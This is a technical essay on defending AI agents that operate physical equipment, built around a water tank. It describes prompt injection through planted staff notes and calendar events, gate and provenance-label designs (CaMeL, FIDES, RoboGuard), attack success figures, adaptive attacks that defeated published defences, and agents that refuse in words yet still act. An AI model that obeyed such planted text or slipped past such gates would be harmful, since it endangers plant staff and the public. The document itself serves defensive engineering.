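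Du and Chan's September 2026 survey gives a mathematical description of the role in which a model adjusts a controller's parameters. If the model's parameter is wrong by δ, and the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of that parameter, the command is wrong by at most L · δ. Line 6 of the tank's program multiplies the setpoint by 0.01, so a setpoint that is 0.5 m too high adds at most 0.005 m³/s. If the controller can absorb a disturbance of that size, the tank's level stays within a band whose width depends on δ.

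Du and Chan call this a template for proofs and say the field's main open problem is the lack of actual stability proofs. The template assumes a known limit on how often the model makes large errors. Nobody has a reliable figure for a model that reads hostile text, so a range check has to limit the error instead. The guarantee weakens if the model is allowed to adjust anything besides the setpoint. A controller that is stable at each of two settings can become unstable when it is repeatedly switched between them, and the survey found little analysis of such switching.

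According to the survey, guarantees generally weaken as the model moves closer to the fast control loop. They are strongest when the model is used only at design time, such as to write a controller program that engineers verify before it runs, and weakest when the model issues movements directly. This ranking applies before a separate limiter is added. With the limiter, a tank whose agent sets the inflow has the same protection against overflow as the other designs, but the agent could still let the tank run dry.

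*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects from a fixed set of actions to defend networks of small connected devices. Language models propose combinations from a catalogue of ten defences, and ordinary code makes the final selection, rejecting combinations that conflict or need too much computing power. The system never activated conflicting defences in runs of 500 and 1,000 decisions. This is expected, because the code is designed to reject conflicts, and it doesn't show that the chosen defences were the right ones. An attacker who distorts the models' input can still influence which defences they propose.

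### The gate between the agent and the valve

Suppose the tank's owner lets the agent keep its `fill` tool, which opens the inlet at a given flow for a given time. A gate, meaning ordinary software between the agent and the valve, then processes every call in this order:

1. **Least privilege.** The agent has only the tools its present task requires. An agent that answers questions about the level has no `fill`.
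2. **Schema and mode.** Every parameter is present, with the right type and unit and within its range. The gate fills in no defaults. It rejects the call if the maintenance flag is on or the level reading is more than 10 seconds old.
3. **Provenance labels.** The gate looks up the recorded sources of each argument and of the decision to call this tool.
4. **Policy.** A short program decides from these sources whether to allow the call, deny it or hold it.
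5. **Command limiter.** The limiter reduces the flow to what the present level permits.
6. **Human approval.** If the policy holds the call, a person decides.

The level may change while a call waits for approval, so an approved call has to pass the mode check and the limiter again. The limiter also keeps running while the inlet is open. The valve's controller must accept `fill` commands only from the gate, because an agent with any other route to the valve could bypass all six steps.

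A provenance label is kept with a value and records where the value came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one kind of label as the set of everyone who may have written to the data. When a program combines two values, the result gets the union of their sets. For example, if a program calculates a filling time from an amount in a staff note and a flow rate the operator chose, the filling time's label contains both the note and the operator.

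The tank's policy can then be very short:

```
trusted = {"operator", "level sensor", "fixed program"}

def check_fill(sources):
    for item in ("choice of tool", "flow", "seconds"):
        if not sources[item] <= trusted:     # a source is not on the list
            return "hold"
    return "allow"
```

The policy holds any call with a source that isn't on the list, including sources nobody anticipated when writing the list. The policy has to be code that the agent can't change. If the same rule were written into the model's instructions, it would only be more text in the model's input, and the planted text could override it.

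### Three requests to fill the tank

An operator tells the agent to fill the tank "at 20" for a minute, meaning 20 litres per second, and the model passes on the number 20. The schema allows 0 to 0.02 m³/s, so the range check rejects the call. The gate shouldn't guess the intended unit, because the range check would accept several interpretations: 20 litres per second is 0.02 m³/s, 20 m³ per hour is about 0.0056 m³/s, and 20% of the valve's maximum is 0.004 m³/s. Instead, the gate returns an error that states the required unit and range, and the agent asks the operator what "20" meant. The corrected call goes through every step again.

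A range check doesn't catch every such mistake. If the operator says "15" and means cubic metres per hour, the right value is about 0.0042 m³/s. If the model treats it as litres per second, it sends 0.015 m³/s, which passes the check. The agent should therefore restate the amount to the operator in a form that is easy to judge, such as the level the tank will reach.

In the second request, the operator asks for 0.018 m³/s for a minute with the water at 4.6 m. The call passes the schema, and the policy allows it because both numbers come from the operator. The barrier function limits the flow to 0.08 × (4.8 − 4.6) = 0.016 m³/s at this level, so the limiter reduces the flow to 0.016 m³/s and keeps reducing it as the water rises. If nobody is drawing water, the tank receives about 0.56 m³ in that minute instead of 1.08 m³. The gate has to report the actual amount to the agent, which might otherwise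 order another fill to make up the difference or tell the operator that the job is done.

The tank's highest setpoint is 4.5 m, but that limit doesn't apply to `fill`, which bypasses the setpoint. If the owner wants the agent to stay within the limit, the policy needs a rule that enforces it. Replacing `fill` with a tool that only changes the setpoint would be simpler.

In the third request, the water is at 2.0 m and the operator asks the agent to follow today's staff note, which is to add 3,000 litres. The agent calls `fill(flow=0.01, seconds=300)`, which would raise the water to 2.75 m. Both values are within range, and the limiter would not reduce the flow. But the agent derived the 300 seconds from the note, so the policy holds the call for approval.

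Holding a fill for review can prevent harm even when the fill can't overflow the tank. The limiter checks only the water level, so it would allow a fill while a technician who forgot to set the maintenance flag is working inside the tank. A person who reads the note may know about the technician, or may notice that nobody on the staff wrote the note.

### Why a model can't make the last check

Using the agent's model, or a second one, to judge whether a call is safe would be easier than building a gate, but the planted text can mislead the judging model too if it reads the same note. If it doesn't, it has only the call to judge, and `fill(flow=0.01, seconds=300)` looks the same no matter who wanted it.

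A low error rate is little protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. Suppose the judging model misses 1% of attacks and its errors are independent. If somebody plants 100 different notes, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. By contrast, the code in `check_fill` always returns the same result for the same labels.

Feng and colleagues point out that text-based guardrails don't check whether an action is compatible with the hardware and its surroundings, and that an instruction with no harmful words can cause a dangerous movement. A model that judges the wording is still useful for raising alarms early, as long as the gate doesn't depend on it.

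### How CaMeL keeps notes out of the plan

The gate's labels are useful only if they carry over from the data the model reads to the calls it makes. Any source the model has read may have influenced a call, so the cautious solution is to label the call with all of them. An agent that has opened one note would then need approval for every later fill, even one the operator dictates word for word.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed a way round this in 2023, the dual LLM pattern, with one model that plans and another that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

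1. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the plan needs something from an untrusted text, the program calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only a value in a set format.
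4. The interpreter attaches a label to each value, recording its sources and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

For the request to do what today's note says, with the operator specifying that it concerns an amount of water, the plan might be:

```
note = read_note("today")
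litres = ask_quarantined("How many litres does this ask for?", note, int)
fill(flow=0.01, seconds=litres // 10)      # 0.01 m³/s is 10 litres a second
```

A sentence planted in the note can't add a fourth line to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the note. The same approach would also have stopped the calendar invitations that operated household devices, because a plan for listing today's events contains no command to open a window and an event's title can't add one.

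The planted text can still change the value of `litres`. If it changes the value to 30,000, the program requests 3,000 seconds of filling, which is within the schema's range. Without a limiter, a tank already at 2.0 m would overflow after 20 minutes. The dual LLM pattern alone doesn't prevent this. CaMeL added the labels so that the policy can check whether the filling time came from the note.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to several cooperating agents. This addresses messages from other agents, which are among the harder paths to trace. In one example, planted text reaches a database agent and then the agent that coordinates the work. Both agents treat the text as untrusted because they receive it as tool output, so it can't change either agent's plan.

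### How FIDES hides untrusted data

CaMeL has to write its plan before it has any results. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the model choose one step at a time and see trusted results along the way. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both as versions of the dual LLM pattern, because both keep untrusted data from tainting the planning model's input. For the same note, FIDES would proceed like this:

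1. The planning model calls the tool that reads the note. The result is less trusted than anything in the conversation so far, so the software stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks a quarantined model how many seconds the inlet must run to deliver the amount in that variable. The answer goes into a second variable, also labelled untrusted.
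3. The planning model calls `fill` with the second variable as the filling time. It hasn't seen the contents of either variable.
4. The software checks the labels. The choice of `fill` is trusted because it depends only on the operator's request, but the filling time is untrusted, so the policy stops the call.

A policy can treat each argument of a tool call differently. For a tool that sends messages, Costa and colleagues would require a trusted recipient but allow text from a web search in the message.

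The planning model can also read a variable's contents, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy, and the policy check blocks consequential actions from that point on. Hiding data in variables avoids this as long as the model doesn't need to read the data.

Some tasks do depend on the contents. If the operator says "fill the tank if a note asks for it", the model has to check whether one does. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model answer only yes or no, and allowing a policy to accept such answers because a single bit can't carry an instruction. That is reasonable against prompt injection, but a single bit can still cause physical damage, as with the tank's maintenance flag. An engineer should judge a yes/no answer by the worst action it can trigger.

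### Blocked attacks and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office tasks in four environments, with planted instructions that try to misuse the agent's tools. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Without any protection, 152 attacks succeeded. Having the model discard the tools it didn't need before starting, a form of least privilege, reduced this to 20. FIDES let 21 attacks through without its policy checks and none with them.

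The count of zero successful attacks against FIDES depends on two choices the researchers made. First, they labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A plant's engineer has no such list of attacks and may trust a field that somebody later attacks. Second, they reviewed the results by hand and excluded three attacks that the benchmark had counted as successes against FIDES. Their exclusions across the various agents included attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions. Excluding those attacks is fair for an agent that acts, but if an operator relies on the agent's summaries to set the level, a falsified summary is a successful attack.

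The protection costs a large share of the completed tasks. These are the completion rates without an attack, in percent:

| Agent | Office documents | Travel | Banking | Team chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
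| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The main reported result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both run under the same checks. Replacing an unprotected agent with FIDES, however, would lower the average task completion rate from 84% to 50%.

About 24 of those 34 percentage points are lost before any policy check, largely because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. A better model should recover much of that. With OpenAI's o1, the rate for travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL's drawbacks will shrink as models improve at planning and writing code. Part of the remaining loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a defence against planted instructions has to prevent.

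*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks while completing about as many tasks as before. AgentDojo involves no physical equipment, so these results don't show how much useful work a plant would lose.

Trusted data also doesn't guarantee a sound decision. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious from the amount alone, without reading the hidden description, and changed the password. No policy blocked the change, because every value the model had used was trusted. Similarly, if a model made an arithmetic error while carrying out a tank operator's clear request, its command would pass the provenance check, and the limiter would have to prevent an overflow.

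### Checking the whole plan before it starts

CaMeL checks tool calls against its policies one at a time, while the plan is running. Nikolaou and colleagues object that it is hard to write such a policy to require that something happen later, and that if the last step of a plan breaks a rule, CaMeL will already have carried out all the earlier ones.

Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines the plan first. It converts the program into a state machine, which is a diagram of every point the program can reach and every possible next step. A model checker, a tool that searches such diagrams exhaustively, then tests rules about entire runs. Two rules for a tank whose tools open and close the inlet separately could be:

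- On every path, whenever the plan opens the inlet, it later closes it.
- If an amount comes from the quarantined model, the inlet stays closed until the operator has confirmed the amount.

If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it, and the privileged model uses that path to write a better plan. Checking in advance is valuable for machines because a robot can't undo a half-finished task as easily as a program can delete a file.

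The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it may find a violation on a path the program would never take. It also leaves rules about concrete values, such as the water level at the time of a fill, to CaMeL's checks during the run, because those values aren't known when the model writes the plan. Even if the plan contains a command to close the valve, the computer may crash before reaching it, so the inlet still needs its own timer. The researchers evaluated CaMeLoT on office tasks and computer security work, not on machines.

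### RoboGuard and plans for robots

CaMeL and FIDES both trust the user, so neither would stop a person who asks a robot to do harm. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, address that case with RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan against its surroundings:

1. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes general rules in plain language, such as not to harm anyone, and describes the robot's available actions.
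2. While it works, the robot maintains a map of places and objects.
3. A separate model receives the rules and the map but not the user's request. It reasons step by step and turns the rules into precise constraints, such as "never go to region 2" if a person is standing there.
4. Ordinary software compares the plan with these constraints. It passes a plan that satisfies them and replaces one that doesn't.

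The researchers prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the constraints, but the proof doesn't cover whether the constraints are right. RoboGuard relies on a language model's judgement for that, though it protects the model from the user's wording.

RoboGuard was tested with GPT-4o on seven kinds of harmful request, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. Each kind was phrased ten ways and tried in three simulated environments, giving 210 trials per attack. The strongest attack prepared in advance made the unprotected planner accept 92.3% of the requests, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. When the attacker could observe RoboGuard's internal state and adapt, the rate rose to 5.2%. All ten harmless tasks still worked.

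On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests. If its true failure rate were 8%, it would still stop all 35 about 5% of the time. The test also used only seven different requests, each phrased five ways, so it is weaker evidence than a test with 35 different requests.

In one set of tests, removing the step-by-step reasoning raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%, and making the model's answers more random then raised it to 25.7%. An engineer who replaces the model with a cheaper or faster one should repeat the tests.

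The remaining failures came mostly from constraints the model missed, for example because a hammer can be a tool or a weapon. A knife near a toddler poses the same difficulty. RoboGuard also needs a correct map, and the attacks it was tested against changed only the request. A false image that made the map record a doll as an apple would remove the reason for a constraint. If the mapping software copied the wording of signs into object names, planted text could also reach the protected model. The researchers acknowledge the dependence on the map and say their type of constraint may not suit cases where the physics of movement matters. Those cases also need a command limiter.

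### When to ask a person

Approval works when the person has information that the gate lacks and enough time to use it. It fails in several predictable ways.

Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue. If staff are asked to approve 100 calls a day and one in a thousand is bad, a bad one arrives about every ten days, and by then most people approve without reading. The gate should therefore require approval only when a label or a rule gives a specific reason. The labels make this practical at the tank, because fills that the operator specifies completely need no approval.

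An attacker can also try to persuade the approver. If the agent writes the explanation on the approval screen, planted text may have influenced that explanation. The gate should write the screen itself and show the original note instead of a summary:

> The inlet runs at 0.01 m³/s for 300 seconds, raising the level from 2.00 m to 2.75 m if nobody draws water. The time comes from a staff note entered at the main desk at 14:05.

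An agent's commands can add up to a dangerous total, as the repeated trim commands did on the 737 MAX. A person approving each command separately can miss this, so the approval screen should also show how much the agent has added that day.

A person may also take too long to approve a command. A tank at 4.0 m can overflow in 200 seconds, so overflow protection can't wait for someone to respond. Only commands that open the inlet should need approval. The agent may close it at any time, unless firefighters or others depend on the supply. An approval should expire after a minute or so, because the approver judged the situation as it was at that moment.

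A planning model can also defer to a person when its uncertainty is high. Du and Chan describe setting the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases. Its guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the past ones. An attacker can break that assumption, so the method is better suited to ambiguous requests than to requests planted by an attacker.

### The December 2025 guidance for operators

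Nine government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have published joint advice on using AI in waterworks, power stations and similar plants. The lead agency's name is on CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It is voluntary and imposes no requirements. For an operator considering an AI agent, the main recommendations are:

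- First establish whether existing technology already meets the need.
- Require suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and to let the operator switch it off.
- Send data out of the plant's network to the AI system, instead of giving that system a permanent connection into the network.
- Test on separate equipment before using the system in production.
- Limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.
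- Log inputs and outputs, and give the AI an identity distinct from those of people and other machines.
- Set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and keep staff practised in working without the AI.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because such models can invent plausible but false answers. They use "safety" to mean only physical safety. On that reading, the tank's agent may decide when to fill the tank, as long as the limiter and the float switch can prevent an overflow without the agent.

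CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. Keeping a human in the loop, as they recommend, therefore can't replace automatic limits. Their guidance lists prompt injection among the risks but gives little detail on how to defend against it, so an engineer has to take that from designs such as CaMeL and FIDES.

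An agent with a `fill` tool is hard to reconcile with the advice on network connections, because its commands have to travel into the plant. It is safer to send the tank's level out over the one-way link and have the agent suggest a setpoint on a screen in the office. The operator decides whether to enter it, and the controller checks it like any other setpoint. The owner loses automatic filling but doesn't have to add a new route to the valve.

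## Testing whether the checks and separations hold

Normal operation doesn't test the tank's checks, limits and barriers, so a mistyped limit or a cable in the wrong socket can disable one without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore have to decide what counts as a pass, then send each protection the bad data it is meant to stop.

### A test plan for the tank

The tests use the real controllers, wired to a simulator that calculates the water level and produces the sensor signals. Testers can therefore simulate an overflow repeatedly without spilling water. The simulator also records the true level, while the controller's log contains any false level the tester sent.

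| Test | What the tester does | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary values | Sends setpoints of 499, 500, 4,500 and 4,501 mm | The program accepts only 500 and 4,500 |
| Malformed messages | Sends 18 and 20 bytes, then an undefined code in each code field | The program rejects them all and keeps its setpoint |
| Stale and reordered messages | Delays a reply by four seconds, repeats an old one, swaps two | The program rejects every reply that is late or doesn't match the latest request |
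| Lost level reading | Cuts the level signal with the water at 4.0 m | An alarm after 10 seconds, and the inlet starts closing within 150 |
| Flood | Sends 14,900 packets a second for a minute | The valve command still comes every second, and at most 14 setpoint messages get through |
| Cut links | Sends messages to the controller from the office network and the note computer | None arrives |
| Corrupted memory | Flips each bit of the stored setpoint and of its second copy, one at a time | The program switches to 2.0 m before the next valve command and raises an alarm |
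| One false sensor | Freezes the level signal at 2.0 m, with a setpoint of 4.5 m | An alarm by the twelfth reading, and the water stays at or below 4.8 m |
| False values that agree | Also reports an outflow equal to the inflow | The float switch closes the inlet, and the water stays at or below 4.85 m |
| Ordinary operation | Replays four weeks of recorded plant data | The program accepts every genuine setpoint and raises at most three false alarms |

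The last test is necessary because a program that rejected everything would pass several of the others.

A test message should be valid in every respect except one. If the tester changes the setpoint to 4,501 but keeps the old checksum, the program rejects the message because of the checksum, and the range check never runs. So the test tool has to recompute the checksum after each change, and the tester has to confirm that the program rejected the message for the expected reason. After each bad message, the tester should send an ordinary one to check that the program still accepts it.

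The setpoint field has only 65,536 possible values. A tester who sends one every five seconds can try them all in just under four days and see whether the range check handles each one correctly.

The pass condition doesn't include an alarm when the false values agree, because the flow balance can't detect them and only the float switch can stop the water. The 4.85 m limit allows for the rise in water level while the valve closes.

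The memory test passes for single flipped bits, but the check misses 16 of the 496 ways to flip two of the 32 bits. In these cases, the same bit flips in both stored numbers, so one rises by exactly as much as the other falls and they still add up to 65,535. When that happens, the command limiter has to keep the water below 4.8 m.

Each protection also needs a test with the earlier ones switched off. With the range check in place, a setpoint of 5.5 m never reaches the command limiter, so a broken limiter would go unnoticed. The tester should disable the range check on the test bench, send 5.5 m, and confirm that the water approaches 4.8 m without crossing it.

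### Searching for wrong limits with RVFuzzer

These tests don't check whether the 4,500 mm limit is itself correct. *RVFUZZER* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) searched for incorrect limits in ArduPilot and PX4, two popular drone control programs. An operator can change many of their settings by radio during a flight, and the program should refuse any value that would make the drone unstable.

RVFuzzer is a fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates many unusual inputs. Most fuzzers look for program crashes, but a program can fly a drone into the ground without crashing itself. RVFuzzer therefore measures how the simulated drone moves. If r is the state the controller is aiming for, such as a tilt angle, and x is the observed state, the average gap over a time window w is

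deviation = (1/w) ∫ |r(s) − x(s)| ds.

The tool reports a fault if the deviation exceeds a threshold, or if r itself strays persistently from the mission. It finds the highest safe value of a setting like this:

1. Leave all other settings at their defaults.
2. Fly a simulated mission with a value halfway between the default and the maximum.
3. If the drone becomes unstable, search the lower half next. Otherwise, search the upper half.
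4. Repeat until the remaining interval is very small.

Searching a range of 65,536 values takes only 16 flights. The method assumes that once a setting has made the drone unstable, a more extreme value won't make it stable again. If a setting were dangerous only between 40 and 50, the search could miss that range.

The search found 89 bugs. In 63 cases the program accepted dangerous values outside the documented range, and in the other 26 the documented range itself included dangerous values. A reviewer who compared the code with its documentation would have missed all 26.

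A bug can make a check useless, as one did in ArduPilot. The program was supposed to refuse any new speed below a minimum of 1 m/s, but it compared the minimum with the current speed instead of the new one. A drone flying at 10 m/s therefore accepted a command for 0.2 m/s, then refused every command to speed up again because its current speed was below the minimum. The tank's test plan would expose this kind of error because it sends an ordinary message after each bad one.

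Other settings and the weather also affected which values were safe. When only PX4's maximum pitch rate varied, 0.4% of its documented range was dangerous. With other settings at their extremes, the figure rose to 88.1%. ArduPilot's maximum tilt angle had no dangerous values in calm or medium wind, but 13% of its range was dangerous in strong wind. For the tank, this means repeating the setpoint tests with the outlet shut, with customers drawing the full flow, and with the maintenance flag on.

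The count of 89 bugs needs some caution. Two were already known. When the paper appeared, the developers had confirmed eight of the other 87 and fixed seven, and the rest were still under review. All the flights were simulated and used one drone model.

Later tools use more knowledge of the machine to choose inputs or recognise failures. *PGFUZZ*, by Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, checks the vehicle's behaviour against written safety policies. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, describes a fuzzer that accounts for a robot's size, path and time to impact. *ConTest* uses Lyapunov functions, which measure how far a system is from its resting state and shrink over time if the system is stable. It found 253 input-validation bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, of which 58 were previously unknown, and the vendors acknowledged 54. The first search had missed bugs of this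 kind in both programs.

### Robustness tests on 17 autonomous systems

RVFuzzer changes settings, but bad data can also arrive in messages between a robot's parts. Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, tested 17 systems over five years, including humanoid robots, industrial arms, and unmanned land, air and sea vehicles. Their tool sits between the parts of a running system and briefly changes selected message fields, such as by replacing every speed with not-a-number. All other messages pass unchanged, so the control loop keeps working. The tool then checks for crashes and safety violations, such as a vehicle moving while its emergency stop is on.

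The researchers analysed more than 150 bugs from the 11 projects whose results they could disclose:

- In 42% of cases, one bad value in one field was enough to trigger the bug.
- At least 74 bugs appeared only if ordinary messages came before or after the bad one, for instance to put a vehicle into reverse.
- Checks on single values would have prevented 58 bugs, and checks on relations between values another 40. Neither would have prevented 14.

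One robot compared its speed with a limit without checking for not-a-number values. When the speed took that value, the comparison did not detect that the robot was moving too fast, and the robot kept accelerating.

These results support simple checks, which would have prevented 98 of the 112 bugs that the researchers could classify this way. But the testers inserted mostly exceptional values, which simple checks are good at catching. Most of the systems were also prototypes, so a certified product may have fewer such bugs.

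False values chosen to fit the situation are much harder to reject than obviously abnormal ones. *Securing Autonomous Service Robots through Fuzzing, Detection, and Mitigation* (2020) compared three ways of feeding a robot false sensor data to make it hit an obstacle. The first produced obviously abnormal values, which the robot rejected in all 30 trials. The second used random values and worked in five of 30. The third tracked the robot and its surroundings, sent values that fitted the situation at the right moment, and worked every time. A test using only the abnormal values would have made the robot appear safe.

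### AI agents and attackers who adapt

The same problem affects tests of AI agents. Testing with a fixed list of planted notes shows only whether the agent resists those notes, while a real attacker can read about the defence, try a note and revise it based on the result.

In October 2025, a group including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini tested 12 published defences against planted instructions and related attacks. Most of the defences had been published with attack success rates near zero. When the group tailored its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the RoboGuard tests on robot plans, tailoring the attacks also raised their success rate, but by less.

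The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break a rule and succeeded more than 60,000 times, about once in 30 attempts. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier and operated no physical equipment, so this rate doesn't predict how a current model would behave at a plant.

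The best way to test the tank's gate is to replace the model with a short program that sends the most dangerous calls it can construct, as if an attacker controlled the model completely. If the gate stops these calls, its protection doesn't depend on how well any model resists planted text.

The policy function `check_fill` is small enough to test completely. Suppose there are six sources: the operator, the level sensor, fixed programs, staff notes, the calendar and the forecast. A label can contain any combination of them, so there are 2⁶ = 64 labels. The function checks three labels, which gives 64³ = 262,144 cases. It should allow a call only if all three labels are non-empty and contain only trusted sources. With three trusted sources, there are seven such labels, so the function should allow 7³ = 343 cases, but it allows 512.

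The other 169 cases contain at least one empty label. The function looks for an untrusted source, finds none in an empty label and lets the value through. A value that the model invented could end up with such a label, because it has no source. The corrected condition is:

```
if not sources[item] or not sources[item] <= trusted:
    return "hold"
```

To check whether the labels themselves are right, the tester needs a separate test that uses the real agent, with planted text at every entry point and attackers who know the policy. The tester should record what the valve did, because an agent may refuse in words and still make the tool call.

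### What a proof can add

The tank's 19-byte setpoint message can take about 5.7 × 10⁴⁵ values, so tests can't try them all, but a mathematical proof can cover them.

EverParse, a tool from Microsoft and its research partners, takes an engineer's description of a message format and generates a parser in C, together with a proof that a computer checks. The proof establishes that the parser stays within its memory, accepts only messages that fit the description, and never reads the same byte twice. Reading each byte only once prevents another device from changing a value between the check and its use. Microsoft uses such parsers in the network software of Hyper-V, which runs several virtual computers on one machine.

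The proof doesn't establish that the description is right. If an engineer writes 45,000 instead of 4,500 as the highest setpoint, the verified parser will accept a setpoint of 45 m. The program that calls the parser must also discard any input the parser rejects.

The best-known proof of separation concerns seL4, an operating-system core that can serve as a separation kernel. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what its specification requires. Early use and testing had exposed 16 defects, and the proof work exposed another 144. Later proofs established that a program can't change memory it has no permission to change. For the tank, that rules out a long note overwriting the setpoint, provided that several assumptions hold:

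- The processor works as the proof's model describes, and memory keeps its contents. A flipped bit breaks this assumption.
- The start-up code and some low-level code that the original proof left out are correct.
- Devices that write directly to memory go through a protection unit with the right settings.
- The configuration gives each program only the permissions it should have.
- The plant uses a processor and a kernel version that the proof covers.

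The original proof also doesn't establish how long anything takes, so the valve program's time slot needs separate analysis. The test plan should cover each assumption behind the proof, for example by flipping bits in memory and trying every forbidden link.

### Fifteen million flight plans

A system can fail after years of trouble-free service, which operators often cite as evidence that it is safe. NATS's flight planning system had processed more than 15 million flight plans over five years, according to NATS, when a single plan stopped it in August 2023.

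Suppose each plan has the same probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others. The probability that n plans all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for any n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For 15 million plans, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per plan. At 3 million plans a year, that still allows 0.6 failures a year, or one every 20 months.

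Three failures in five years is 0.6 a year, however many plans the system processed. To show with the same confidence that failures happen less than once every ten years, NATS would have needed 30 years without a failure.

The calculation also requires conditions that rarely hold. Winkler, Smith and Fryback's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* states the rule for independent trials. Flight plans aren't independent, because airlines fly the same routes every day, and the thousandth plan for a route adds little information to the first. A new route can still contain a combination that appeared in none of the earlier plans.

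The program must also stay the same. According to an addendum to the independent review of the failure, the manufacturer rewrote much of the software in 2021. If the rewritten version had been in service for two years, the bound is 3 / 2 = 1.5 failures a year.

NATS also tested the system before it went into service, using large volumes of historic and simulated flight plans. Nobody can test every combination, which is why NATS calls this testing reasonable, but that limit doesn't fully explain why the tests missed the fault. NATS had written a detailed guide to extracting the UK part of a route, including the step the programmers missed. It did not turn all of the guide's steps into formal requirements, and the tests concentrated on the final output. Testing each step in the guide would probably have exposed the missing one, without anyone having to foresee the flight that triggered the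 failure.

By the same rule, operating experience can prove little about high integrity levels. SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of continuous operation. Demonstrating that rate from service alone takes 300,000 hours (34 years) without a failure, and demonstrating the SIL 3 rate takes 3,400 years.

### Wrong output and silent failure

A test that only checks whether a program keeps running will miss most of the failures that have caused serious harm in aerospace. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, written for NASA, reviews 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace. In 47 of the 55 incidents (85%), the software produced wrong output. In the other eight, it stopped producing output or fell far behind.

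| | Wrong output | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 47 | 8 |
| A restart would have helped | 1 | 3 |

A watchdog timer raises an alarm when a program stops responding, so it can't detect a valve program that sends the wrong command on time every second. Restarting such a program seldom helps, because it will usually repeat the error.

Hutchison and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, with crashes and hangs revealing about 69% of their bugs. Part of the difference arises because many of the systems they tested had no written safety rules to check. In one system that did, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without any crash or hang. Crashes are also easier to find and fix before a system enters service, so bugs that produce wrong outputs are more likely to remain.

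In 40% of NASA's incidents, additional code could have prevented the failure. Tests that exercise only the existing code can't reveal what is missing, so Prokop recommends reserving part of the testing for abnormal and random inputs and using real sensor hardware. The error came from the program's logic in 58% of incidents, stored data in 16%, sensor input in 15% and commands in 11%. A plant that tests its software thoroughly but lets staff change stored limits without a test can still miss errors in stored data.

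These percentages cover only serious, well-documented incidents. Among all software faults, the share of silent failures is probably higher, because nobody writes a report when a restart fixes a frozen computer. Some classifications also depend on judgement. The review counts Ariane 501 as wrong output because the steering computer received a false signal, even though the inertial units had shut down their processors.

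### The evidence an assessor should ask to see

An assessor who has to judge the tank, or any similar system, can ask for the following:

1. A trace from each hazardous command back to its sources, with a date later than the last change to the software or the network.
2. At least one test for every condition in the acceptance rules, with one value that should pass and one that should fail.
3. Test records with the exact input, the true state of the process from an independent measurement, and the versions of the software and settings.
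4. The tests that failed, what the engineers changed, and the results of repeating the whole plan afterwards. A record without any failures suggests that the tests were too easy or that somebody left results out.
5. Tests of each protection with the earlier ones switched off.
6. For any claim based on clean service, the number of trials, the software version, the definition of a failure, and the reason for treating the trials as independent.
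7. For any proof, the exact property it establishes, the list of assumptions, and the test or inspection that covers each assumption.
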